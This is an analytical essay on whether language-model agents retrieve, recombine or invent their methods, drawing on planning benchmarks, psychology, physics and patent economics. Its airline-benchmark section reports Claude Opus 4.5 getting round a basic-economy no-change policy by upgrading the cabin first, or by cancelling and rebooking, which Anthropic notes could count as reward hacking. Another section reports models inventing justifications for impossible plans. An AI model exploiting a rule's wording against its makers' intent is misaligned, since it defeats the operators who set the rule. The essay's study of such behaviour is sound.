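# Recombination and invention in language-model agents, and whether the difference matters for safety

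## What it means for an agent's method to be new

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code, searching a database or sending messages, to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents sometimes reach their goals in ways their designers did not foresee, and researchers disagree about where these methods come from. Some hold that the model reproduces or rearranges what people have already written. Others point to results from 2026 that no earlier text contained, including the proof concerning the Unique Games conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of approximate computation. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it arises because the two sides use the word "new" to mean different things.

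### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, it draws the next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditional on everything before it.

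Developers shape the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, including much of the web, which pulls it towards what people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model then tries tasks, and the training software adjusts it towards attempts that score well with human raters or on an automatic check. The difference matters to the dispute because a high-scoring attempt need not resemble anything a person wrote.

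Developers make an agent by running a language model in a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's request, the latest result from outside and a summary of what has happened so far. It then writes some reasoning and an action, usually a call to a software tool. The surrounding program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. Franceschelli and Musolesi stress that this is still repeated next-word prediction. But the loop lets an agent, unlike a model on its own, use material that was in no training text, such as a company's internal rules, and try something else when an attempt fails.

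### Retrieval, recombination and invention

A means is a way of reaching a goal, such as a tactic, a method, a use of a tool or a whole plan. A means is documented if someone has described it in writing. Retrieval is reproducing a documented means, exactly or with small changes to fit the case. Recombination is combining documented means in an arrangement that is not itself documented. Invention is producing a means with at least one essential component that is not documented.

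Suppose a security company asks an agent to break into a test server. If the agent tries the manufacturer's default password, it is retrieving. If it chains two published software flaws in an unpublished sequence, it is recombining. If it finds a type of flaw that nobody has described, and the attack depends on that flaw, it is inventing. The new element must be "essential" because some new elements don't affect the result. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the example of a chef who thinks up a new way to cut carrots, which may make no difference to the stew.

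These terms overlap with three older ones from Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who wrote about creativity in people and computers. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a "conceptual space", the system of rules and habits that generates a field's possibilities, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the space itself and allows ideas that the old rules excluded, as when a composer gives up musical keys altogether.

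Combinational creativity is close to recombination, but invention is broader than transformational creativity. A mathematician who proves a useful lemma by accepted methods has added an undocumented component without changing the rules of mathematics. This difference is easy to miss, and missing it can lead people to misunderstand each other. Franceschelli and Musolesi, writing before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, argued that agents achieve combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity, for which their examples are a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry. Because invention doesn't require transformation, someone could accept their argument and still believe that agents invent.

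Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. *The Creative Mind* calls these psychological and historical creativity. A schoolchild who works out a known proof of Pythagoras' theorem unaided has been creative in the psychological sense but not the historical one. Psychological creativity depends on whether the person has had the idea before. The nearest equivalent test for a language model is whether the idea was in its training text or in the documents in the agent's context.

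Someone who asks whether an agent's method is new might mean new to the designers, new relative to the training text, new to humanity, or new in its components. Boden's distinctions cover the last three. They don't cover whether the method was new to the designers, because that question concerns what a third party expected. It is also the question engineers run into first.

### An airline ticket

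*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known test of customer-service agents from Sierra, a company that builds them. It gives an agent a written company policy and tools for reading and altering a mock booking database, while a second language model plays the customer. Under the policy, customers can't change flights booked in basic economy, which is the cheapest fare on many airlines and usually carries this restriction. The designers wrote each task to have only one correct final state, and a program compares the database with that state when the conversation ends.

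Under the airline policy, agents may not modify basic economy flights, but all reservations, "including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", if the customer pays the difference in price.

In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported on its behaviour in τ²-bench, the successor to Sierra's first test. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy booking by two days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the model's written reasoning. The model first noted that changing the flights was forbidden, and then that changing the cabin was allowed, though the customer wanted different flights. It then combined the two into a plan to upgrade the cabin first and change the flights afterwards, since the ban applied only to basic economy. The test scored this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

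In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that the behaviour appeared without any instruction to look for loopholes and persisted across several checkpoints. Sometimes the model also planned to move the customer back down to the cheaper cabin at the end. In a second loophole, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

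A method can be new in the sense that the system's designers did not expect it. Anthropic called the ticket upgrade "unanticipated", though the record is less clear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines the same route in another task from the airline test, where a customer has a family emergency, and sets out two defensible readings of the policy. In the reading behind the answer marked correct, a ticket sold as basic economy always remains basic economy, so an upgrade doesn't change which rules apply. In the agents' reading, the upgraded ticket is an ordinary economy ticket and the ordinary rules apply. The policy doesn't settle which reading is right, so the designers may have overlooked the route, or they may have considered it and assumed the policy already banned it. Like Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi proposed the upgrade.

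It is even less clear whether the cancelling trick is new. Yao and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the agent declines to change a basic economy ticket but offers to cancel it and book another, which the policy permits within 24 hours of purchase. In that setting at least, the designers had thought of cancelling and rebooking and presented it as good service.

A method can also stop being unanticipated, because the term depends on what particular people expected at a particular date. Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes along with several other faults in set-up and grading. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the corrected ones, while its sibling Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% and 77.4%, so the old grading had hidden a gap of about ten points. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement records that Sierra later adopted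 fixes from outside audits and contributors, including several from Anthropic. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes an airline task in that newer test where the successful route is to upgrade and then change the flight. An agent that balked at the upgrade charge and passed the customer to a human failed.

The method was probably not new relative to the training text, because United Airlines has sold something very like it for years. The Points Guy, a travel news site, reported that United passengers with basic economy tickets could buy a "Switch to Economy" upgrade and then change their flights. On one sample route the upgrade cost $45. Developers collect pretraining text from public web pages like this, though outsiders cannot check whether these particular pages were used to train Claude.

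Even if they did, it would not follow that the model got the idea from them. Both rules were in the policy given to the agent, and agents rely heavily on that document. When Yao and colleagues removed it, the airline score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, fell by about two-thirds. They also put their code and data online in 2024, so a later model's training data could have included the policy itself. Showing that a model took a method from a text is much harder than showing that the text contained it.

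The method was fairly clearly not new to humanity. An unprecedented means is one that nobody had used or described before, and this one had plenty of precedent. United launched its upgrade in February 2021 and added the right to change flights that June, according to The Points Guy. Human agents have given the same advice over the phone. In *Upgrading from Economy Basic to Economy Standard*, a post on a frequent-flyer forum, TechnoTourist quotes a passenger who had booked a trip for early 2023 with Air Canada. The agent told the passenger that the basic fare allowed no changes, then explained that the passenger could upgrade for about $50 per flight in each direction and then change the flight.

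A single earlier forum post can refute the claim that nobody had thought of a method before, but no search can prove it, because people never write down much of what they know. Any judgment that a method is unprecedented is therefore provisional. Such judgments are safest in fields like mathematics, where specialists keep track of which problems are open.

The components of Claude's method were not new. Changing the cabin and changing the flight were both standard operations, and the agent had tools for both. The model added the order in which to do them. Its route was retrieval with small changes if United's product counts as the same means, and recombination if it does not. It was not invention in either case.

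Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss a formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived by simplifying a series of expressions, spotting a pattern in them and proposing a general rule. The formula was new to humanity, but they class it as extrapolation, a step beyond known examples that leaves the basic dimensions of the field unchanged. The ticket and the formula are each new in some respects and old in others, so asking only whether they were new will lead to disagreement.

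### How finely to describe a means

The verdict on the ticket depended on whether United's upgrade and Claude's route are the same means. The facts don't settle this, because the answer depends on how the route is described. If the description includes every detail, such as the reservation number, the dates and the credit card, nobody had ever done it before. If the route is described as paying for a better fare to gain the right to change flights, it dates from 2021 at the latest. If it is described as moving a thing into a category that the rule does not cover, it is about as old as rules are. Importers do this when they alter a product so that it falls under a lower tariff.

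One could also object that United openly sells its upgrade, while Claude's route led to an outcome that the policy, in Anthropic's words, "was designed to prevent". If working against the rule-maker's intention counts as part of the method, then United's product is not a precedent for Claude's route, though the tariff trick still is.

Whether a method counts as invention or recombination also depends on how finely it is divided into components. Every plan is made of old parts at some level. A new computer program consists of instructions listed in the chip's manual, and a new proof consists of inferences found in any logic textbook. At that level, neither Euclid nor an agent has invented anything. If the components are large enough, invention is everywhere, because any block that nobody has written down in exactly that form counts as new. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore look at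 the same log of an agent's actions, disagree about whether it shows invention, and both be right at the level each has chosen.

So a claim about invention needs a stated level and a reason for choosing it. Patent law offers one candidate. As Franceschelli and Musolesi note, most patent systems require that an invention be useful, not previously disclosed, and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. A similar test would treat anything a competent practitioner would do in one step, without further explanation, as a single component. An airline clerk needs no explanation of "upgrade the cabin" and, judging by the Air Canada call, needs none for the whole sequence either. The test is rough, because practitioners differ and what counts as ordinary skill rises over time. But it applies to people and machines alike, which matters more than precision. A critic who breaks an agent's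 proof into known lemmas has to do the same to a human proof. If the human mathematician also turns out to be recombining, as some economists say of all invention, then calling the agent's work recombination no longer distinguishes it from the person's.

Franceschelli and Musolesi add that either the final product or the individual actions leading to it can be new. An agent may take a hundred routine steps and produce something nobody has seen before, or it may take an unusual step that leaves no trace in the result. A study that grades only the finished work or only the steps will therefore miss one kind of novelty.

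People who write rules for agents also have to choose a level of description. The airline policy banned one operation, changing a basic economy flight, but not other operations that had the same result. Anthropic found that the loophole behaviour stopped once the policy stated explicitly that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification. Banning the outcome covered those routes without having to list them, though this was in a small mock airline where the outcome was easy to name.

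One question is how much agents invent, at a level of description that would also credit people with inventing. A separate question is whether this matters for safety, and in particular whether some kind of novelty marks a qualitative break, meaning a difference in kind between systems that calls for different safety methods, not just more of the same. Answering the first does not settle the second. The ticket upgrade was documented and by any reasonable standard was not an invention, yet it got past a written rule. Anthropic's own accounts are mixed on how worrying that is. Its announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" but says that in other contexts such a path could count as reward hacking, where a model games its rules or objectives in unintended ways. The system card treats it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction.

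## The view that agents retrieve and recombine what people have written

People who doubt that agents produce anything new make two claims. The strong claim is that language models cannot solve problems unlike those in their training text. The weaker claim is that models can solve such problems but do not form new concepts or choose new questions. Researchers have tested the strong claim many times since 2022, and its main predictions have failed. They have tested the weaker claim far less, partly because it is less clear how to test it.

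### Approximate retrieval

The best-known version of the strong claim comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has spent much of his career on automated planning. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns an exact copy of a stored record, whereas a language model uses the statistics of its training text to rebuild a likely continuation of the prompt word by word. The result may match no single source and can blend several, so approximate retrieval includes a good deal of recombination.

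Kambhampati worries that we can't tell from a correct answer how a system reached it. An earlier version of the essay, in Communications of the ACM, uses the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but a candidate who answers it well today has probably studied a list of interview questions. A language model's training data in effect includes all such lists.

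He divided planning into knowing the domain (which actions exist, what each requires and what each changes) and assembling actions into a plan whose steps don't undo one another. He granted that models have plenty of domain knowledge and are excellent at suggesting ideas for a separate program to check, but he denied that they could assemble plans. He joked that people could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. He argued that a model's plan for a wedding looks fine because nobody reading it tries to carry it out step by step.

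Claude's ticket upgrade was a small example of assembling in this sense, because the second step was allowed only after the first. If Kambhampati was right, agents should succeed at such sequences only when the sequences resemble something in the training text.

### Planning problems in disguise

His group's main test uses Blocksworld, a toy problem that planning researchers have studied for decades. Blocks stand in towers on a table, a hand can move one block at a time, and the task is to reach a given arrangement. The web has many worked examples, so a model might solve a Blocksworld problem by recalling similar ones.

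To rule this out, the researchers changed the names of the actions and objects but kept the logic the same. Some versions use ordinary words with misleading meanings. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists a vocabulary in which picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. Other versions use meaningless labels, such as "act3" for "stack" in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026). Renaming does not affect the performance of a classical planner, a program that searches through sequences of formally defined actions, because it treats all names as arbitrary. A system that depends on familiar text should lose almost all of its accuracy.

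Early models did fail almost completely when the names in the problems were changed. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, one of 600 with misleading names and none with random names. It did somewhat better in *PlanBench* (2022), the group's public benchmark, with a solved example in the prompt, solving 26 of 600 problems with misleading names and 12 of 600 with random names. Most of the 50 people who tried an ordinary problem found a plan, but the comparison doesn't cover the renamed problems, and people would presumably also struggle with instructions about feasting and craving.

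Two further experiments made other explanations of the result less plausible. Models are good at translating, so a model that could also plan should be able to translate a disguised problem back into blocks, solve it and translate the answer. When *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) gave GPT-4 the dictionary it needed for this, the model's score rose only to 10%. GPT-4 could do each step separately but mostly failed to combine them.

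*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a model trained specifically to plan. It scored zero on Blocksworld problems disguised with new vocabulary. It tended to ignore the new words and answer with the original Blocksworld actions, often in a sequence that would have worked with real blocks. This is an unusually clear case of a model reproducing familiar text instead of solving the problem it was given.

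### What reasoning models score

Results improved in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and their developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, reports that o1-preview solved 37.3% of problems with random names. No ordinary language model had come close to that. A classical planner solved all of them, taking about a quarter of a second on each, while o1-preview took nearly two minutes.

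These problems were small, with three to five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder ones in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and disguised them with random strings. The first three rows below come from Kambhampati's group and include figures from *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025). The other rows come from Corrêa and colleagues.

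| System | Problems | Solved with familiar names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Small Blocksworld | 210 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| o1-preview | Small Blocksworld | 587 of 600 | 317 of 600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Small Blocksworld | 582 of 600 | 256 of 600 |
| GPT-4.1 | Competition tasks | 20 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Competition tasks | 157 of 360 | 93 of 360 |
| GPT-5 | Competition tasks | 205 of 360 | 152 of 360 |
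| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Competition tasks | 245 of 360 | 231 of 360 |
| Best classical planner | Competition tasks | 234 of 360 | 234 of 360 |

Models still solve fewer planning tasks when the tasks are disguised, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about 6% of its solved tasks and stayed almost level with the best classical planner. The approximate retrieval account implied that performance would collapse under disguise, and it no longer does.

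The model might still score well because it recognises the original problems despite the disguise. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini's written reasoning for this. In four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, the reasoning consistently identified the original problem from its structure, while in the other four it never did. If recognition explained the high scores, disguising the problems should have reduced scores more in the unrecognised domains. But Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones.

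Changing the names leaves the form of the problem intact, so Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract task about altering a graph, with no towers or stacking. On the ordinary version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. On the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently beyond 150. When it succeeded, its plans were still the shortest possible.

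These results show signs of learned routines. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, which makes the usual clear-and-stack method inefficient, the model solved about as many problems as before, but its plans were roughly 25–35% longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues found Gemini using the textbook strategy of moving every block to the table and rebuilding from there. So the method is often documented even when the plan is new. As with the airline ticket, whether to call this retrieval depends on the level of description.

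Kambhampati has revised his view in response. He, Stechly and Valmeekam argue that reinforcement learning amounts to "compiling reasoning into retrieval". Over many rounds of training, work that the answer-checking program used to do becomes part of the model's first guess. This account explains why the training needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, since otherwise the checker has no correct answers to select. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether such models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

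They also had evidence that the new models were unreliable. Given problems with no solution, the models confidently produced impossible plans and invented justifications for them. The steps a model writes out also need not be the process that produces its answer. The group checked smaller models trained to imitate a search algorithm and found that many of the written search steps were invalid even when the final answer was right.

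These are good reasons to check a model's plans before trusting them, but they don't support the original claim. If a compiled procedure works on new problems with random names, in domains the model doesn't recognise, then "retrieval" describes where the procedure may have come from, but we can no longer use it to predict which problems the model will fail to solve. The theory was testable because it made those predictions.

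Claims about what models cannot solve have also quickly become outdated. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles in each of three difficult sets. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tested on the first 50 puzzles of each set. They solved all the Snowflake logic puzzles, more than half of the extreme sudokus and about a quarter of the hard mazes.

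The view is still right that agents tend to fall back on what is familiar. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models on 50 mazes that they had to navigate move by move. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Opus 5.5 solved 7, more than any earlier model in the study. But neither model solved any of the 35 mazes that contained a switch and a gate. Route length made almost no difference to their progress, so the difficulty was not in making long plans. According to the study, both models failed "by applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object".

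This failing is narrower than an inability to plan, but it may matter more for agents. A disguised planning problem defines every action exactly. Agents working in a company's software seldom get such definitions and have to work out what an odd button or an undocumented setting does.

### Imitation and innovation

The Berkeley psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) studied children and reached a view similar to the one Kambhampati reached from computer science. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, they define imitation as passing on existing knowledge or skill. This allows for modest generalisation, as when someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf infers that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world, and requires inferences that go beyond what others have passed on. They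 argue that language models are extremely good imitators, but that no part of their training is designed to find out what is true of the world.

Their main experiment tested unusual uses of tools. Participants had to achieve a goal without the normal tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass, and chose among three objects. One was associated with the missing tool but useless for the job (a ruler). Another looked nothing like it but would work (a teapot with a round base). The third was irrelevant (a stove). In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. A system that only follows associations should do well on the second task and badly on the first.

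Adults chose the useful object 95.7% of the time and children aged three to seven 85.2% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 75.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 58.9% and the older text-davinci-003 only 8.9%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the association with the compass evidently pulled text-davinci-003 towards the wrong answer. On the association task, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, about the same as the adults.

The prediction held for the models of 2023, though less firmly than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4's gap with adults is large, but its gap with children is only about nine points, which is less than two standard errors and could be chance. The three OpenAI models also improved steeply from one to the next, and none was a reasoning model. Repeating the questions today would prove little, because the teapot question has now been published. Yiu and colleagues had already run into this problem when some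 models cited the group's earlier articles as the source of their answers.

A perfect score would show that a participant can look past an association to the property that matters. That ability is useful but well short of invention, for the children as much as for the models. The experimenters put the teapot on the list, so participants only had to recognise that it would work. Tracing round an object is also a documented way to draw a circle, and using a teapot for it is at most a recombination.

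Their second line of research comes closer to testing discovery. It uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Sometimes a single block sets it off and sometimes only a combination does. Because the machine and the word are made up, nobody can rely on what they have read. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting with the blocks, but language models failed to work it out from written descriptions of what the children had done and seen.

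The comparison was uneven because the children could try things and the models could only read about them, but this difference fits the theory that innovation requires contact with the world. That requirement also limits how far the theory applies to agents, since an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else has narrow contact with the world through a computer. Yiu and colleagues say that systems which learn by acting are closer to the truth-seeking that children do, although the two they tested were still very limited. Their results are evidence about what a model can learn from text alone, and can't show that an agent with tools will be limited to imitation.

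### Language models as cultural technologies

Gopnik later developed the idea with colleagues in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., *Science*, 2025). They argue that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents, and compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model similarly condenses a vast amount of text. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, more bluntly calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

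Statistical models trained for good average performance give up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, so they should be least reliable in situations that are rare or entirely new. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the point in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, adding that a model may give no sign that it is in an unfamiliar situation. The maze results fit this prediction well, as does the small loss that disguised names still cause. But this weakness has not prevented the mathematical results of 2026, or kept models from matching the best classical planners on disguised tasks. Models still do worse in unfamiliar situations, as predicted, though the gap has shrunk a great deal.

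Farrell and colleagues also predicted that scaling, meaning more data and computing power for the same designs, would not turn large models into agents. It is hard to say whether this prediction has failed, partly because developers also added reinforcement learning and gave models tools, and partly because Farrell and colleagues define an intelligent agent as something that revises its model of the world as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. Current agents do some of this revising within a task, but it is much less clear whether they set themselves new goals. The argument does not rule out artificial agents in principle, because human brains show that physical systems can do both.

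The cultural-technology view allows models to do more than repeat what people have written. Markets produce arrangements that nobody planned, and Farrell and colleagues suggest that models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human" by connecting distant parts of human knowledge. On this view, recombination on a very large scale can produce results that are new to everyone. The view does not imply that the technology is safe. One of their examples is the financial crisis of 2008, which they trace partly to central banks that reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing.

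### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked on AlphaProof, the company's system for proving mathematical statements. He concedes much more than the other sceptics. He doesn't doubt that models can reason, but argues in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) that they lack one kind of inference.

Zahavy takes his categories from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case to derive a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy accepts that models can do the first two. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that they can do everyday abduction, as when a doctor picks the disease that best fits the symptoms. He denies that they can do what he calls manipulative abduction,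 which means imagining a situation and acting within it to form an explanation that no existing text supplies.

His case study is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. He first argues that induction could not have produced it. Newton's theory fitted the data very well, and experiments had shown that all bodies fall at the same rate to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and it might well have kept Newton's theory and added the planet.

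Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because the necessary premises were missing. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's principles. It might even have caught the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann discard a nearly correct equation in 1913, which delayed them by two years. But it could not have supplied the idea that led to the principles. In 1907 Einstein imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy suggests that Einstein drew on a bodily sense of falling and pushing, which a system trained on text lacks. He proposes connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

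A weak point in the argument is its claim that there was no error signal. Zahavy himself says that a conflict between theories bothered Einstein, because Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that a model could find such a conflict by searching the literature. Developers could then reward a model for proposals that remove the conflict, which would provide a signal without new data. Zahavy answers that finding a contradiction is different from finding the right axioms to resolve it. That is true, and it makes the search very hard, but he hasn't shown that it is impossible without a body.

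The evidence for the bodily explanation is also thin, because it rests largely on what Einstein said about his own thinking. In discussing how to train models on records of human thought, Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to have direct access to the processes behind their thinking. General relativity is also an extreme standard. Almost no working physicist has produced anything comparable, so a model that fails to meet it may still be as inventive as most scientists.

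Zahavy predicts that models will derive consequences from founding principles but will not originate such principles in physics. Nothing has refuted this so far. New proofs don't count against it, because he already grants that models can deduce, though he adds that mathematics may need its own kind of jumps. Nobody can repeat Einstein's case with current models, because they were all trained on texts that cover relativity. A fair test would need a model trained only on texts from before 1907. Smaller tests of abduction are possible. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces one for inferring the hidden explanation of observed behaviour, and describes this capacity in language models as still poorly understood.

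### Choosing the question

Zahavy also mentions a difference that doesn't depend on bodies. Someone who proves an open conjecture starts with a question that others have stated, whereas Einstein was trying to build a theory that few people thought physics needed. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a summary of a white paper from Cambridge, makes this the central issue. Like Franceschelli and Musolesi, it credits models with the first two of Boden's kinds of creativity, but it argues that they are weak at revising how a problem is formulated.

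A fair test of this view would need to show who framed the question, which published accounts of AI discoveries often don't do. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) criticises researchers for leaving out the transcripts of their exchanges with the model, which obscures where a discovery came from, and for seldom reporting failed attempts. It adds that outsiders cannot search the training data to check whether a finding was new, which hampers sceptics as much as enthusiasts.

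Even if the weaker claim is true, an agent could still find a method that nobody had described. The user normally supplies the goal, so the agent can look for a means without having to choose a worthwhile question, and it could find one without a new concept. Agents also sometimes reformulate problems during ordinary tasks. Claude, for example, went from asking whether it could change a basic economy flight to asking which ticket would allow the change. That revision is very small compared with Einstein's, but the sceptics have not yet said how large a revision must be to count.

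## The view that invention is itself recombination

Someone can agree with the sceptics that language models recombine what people have written and still reject their conclusion. On this view, human inventors do the same with what they have read and seen, so recombination doesn't limit how new or important a result can be. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he can't have an idea unconnected to everything he has read or experienced, and concludes that people are "bounded by their training data" too.

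Some people who hold this view say that all invention is recombination, and others say only that most of it is. In a remark that Willison (2024) posted on his blog, Jon Udell said that most creative acts recombine known ideas and that models greatly help people do this, but he didn't expect models to produce the few ideas that are genuinely new. A sceptic could agree with all of this and still argue that those few new ideas are the ones that matter.

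### Economists on new combinations

Economists were arguing about this long before language models existed. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (first published in German in 1911), Joseph Schumpeter defined enterprise as carrying out new combinations. The Fraser Institute's *Entrepreneurship, New Combinations of Resources, and the Profit-and-Loss System* (2022) illustrates this with a make-your-own pizza restaurant, where the possible toppings far outnumber the ones that go well together. Schumpeter's definition is about putting a combination into practice, so it leaves open where the idea came from.

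Weitzman (1998) modeled the idea mathematically in *Recombinant Growth*. In his model, new ideas come from pairing old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties, and each successful new idea can then be paired with all the others. His example was Thomas Edison, who paired thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before finding a filament that worked.

An essay on such models, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, gives a numerical example. A society with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and these yield another 61. Progress looks steady for a few more periods and then explodes, with 153 million untested pairs by period six. If each test costs $1 million, the United States could have paid for only 21 million tests with its entire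 output in 2020. The number of possible ideas then hardly matters, and growth depends on how many the economy can afford to test. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating ideas than in processing them "into usable form".

If Weitzman was right, there are already more combinations than people can test, so a machine that can tell which ones are worth testing is far more valuable than one that only generates more.

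The economist Brian Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, gives a similar account of technology. GPS, for example, combines satellites, computer chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks, all of which already existed. Each new technology can become a part of later ones. The triode vacuum tube, an example in Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, became a building block of radio and early computers.

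Arthur's account also has an ingredient that is not a combination. Engineers sometimes use a natural phenomenon that nobody had used before, as they did when they built radar using the reflection of radio waves from metal objects. Arthur answers that they could do so only with existing transmitters, circuits and receivers. That is true, but the equipment only let them find and use the reflection. Rearranging descriptions of the equipment would not have revealed that metal objects reflect radio waves. This is close to Yiu and colleagues' point that children learn things from the world that nobody has told them.

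### What patents and medicines show

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014; journal version 2015), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues measured recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 broad classes. One code covers the use of certain superconductors in measuring and testing.

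Seventy-seven percent of all the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but by the time of the study that share had dropped to about 12%. These figures count codes, not classes, so they don't show that most inventors combine distant fields. Among patents with several codes, around 44% had all of them in a single class. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, had 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

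A patent with several codes may also repeat a set that an earlier patent had. Youn and colleagues found that about 60% of patents introduced a new set of codes, and the rest reused an existing one. That split barely changed in two centuries, although the Patent Office added new codes much more slowly after about 1870. The researchers concluded that combining existing technologies drives invention almost entirely.

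The patent data probably overstate how much of invention is recombination. Examiners use existing codes where they fit, so a new component counts as old if an existing code covers it. The result therefore depends on how finely the Patent Office's codes describe a means.

In chemistry, the choice of what counts as a part is less arbitrary. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke drug molecules down into functional groups, the standard clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Among new anti-allergy drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% contained a group that none had used. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group were worth more, judging by how share prices responded to the patents and how often later patents cited them. But when recombination is removed from Teng's model of the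 industry, growth falls by 80% at first and eventually to zero.

These results support the claim that most, but not all, invention is recombination. A new functional group is a recombination in the sense that it is an arrangement of known atoms, but in that sense every possible drug is a recombination.

There is also evidence that broad knowledge helps invention less than one might expect. Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, studied patents on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny carbon structures. They used software to identify patents whose vocabulary introduced a new topic. Patents that combined distant fields received more citations, a rough sign of economic value, but those that started new topics more often came from searching within a narrow area. Fewer than 1% of the patents were breakthroughs by both measures.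 The study covers only one field, and new vocabulary is an imperfect sign of a new idea, but the results are a reason not to assume that broad training data will make a model original.

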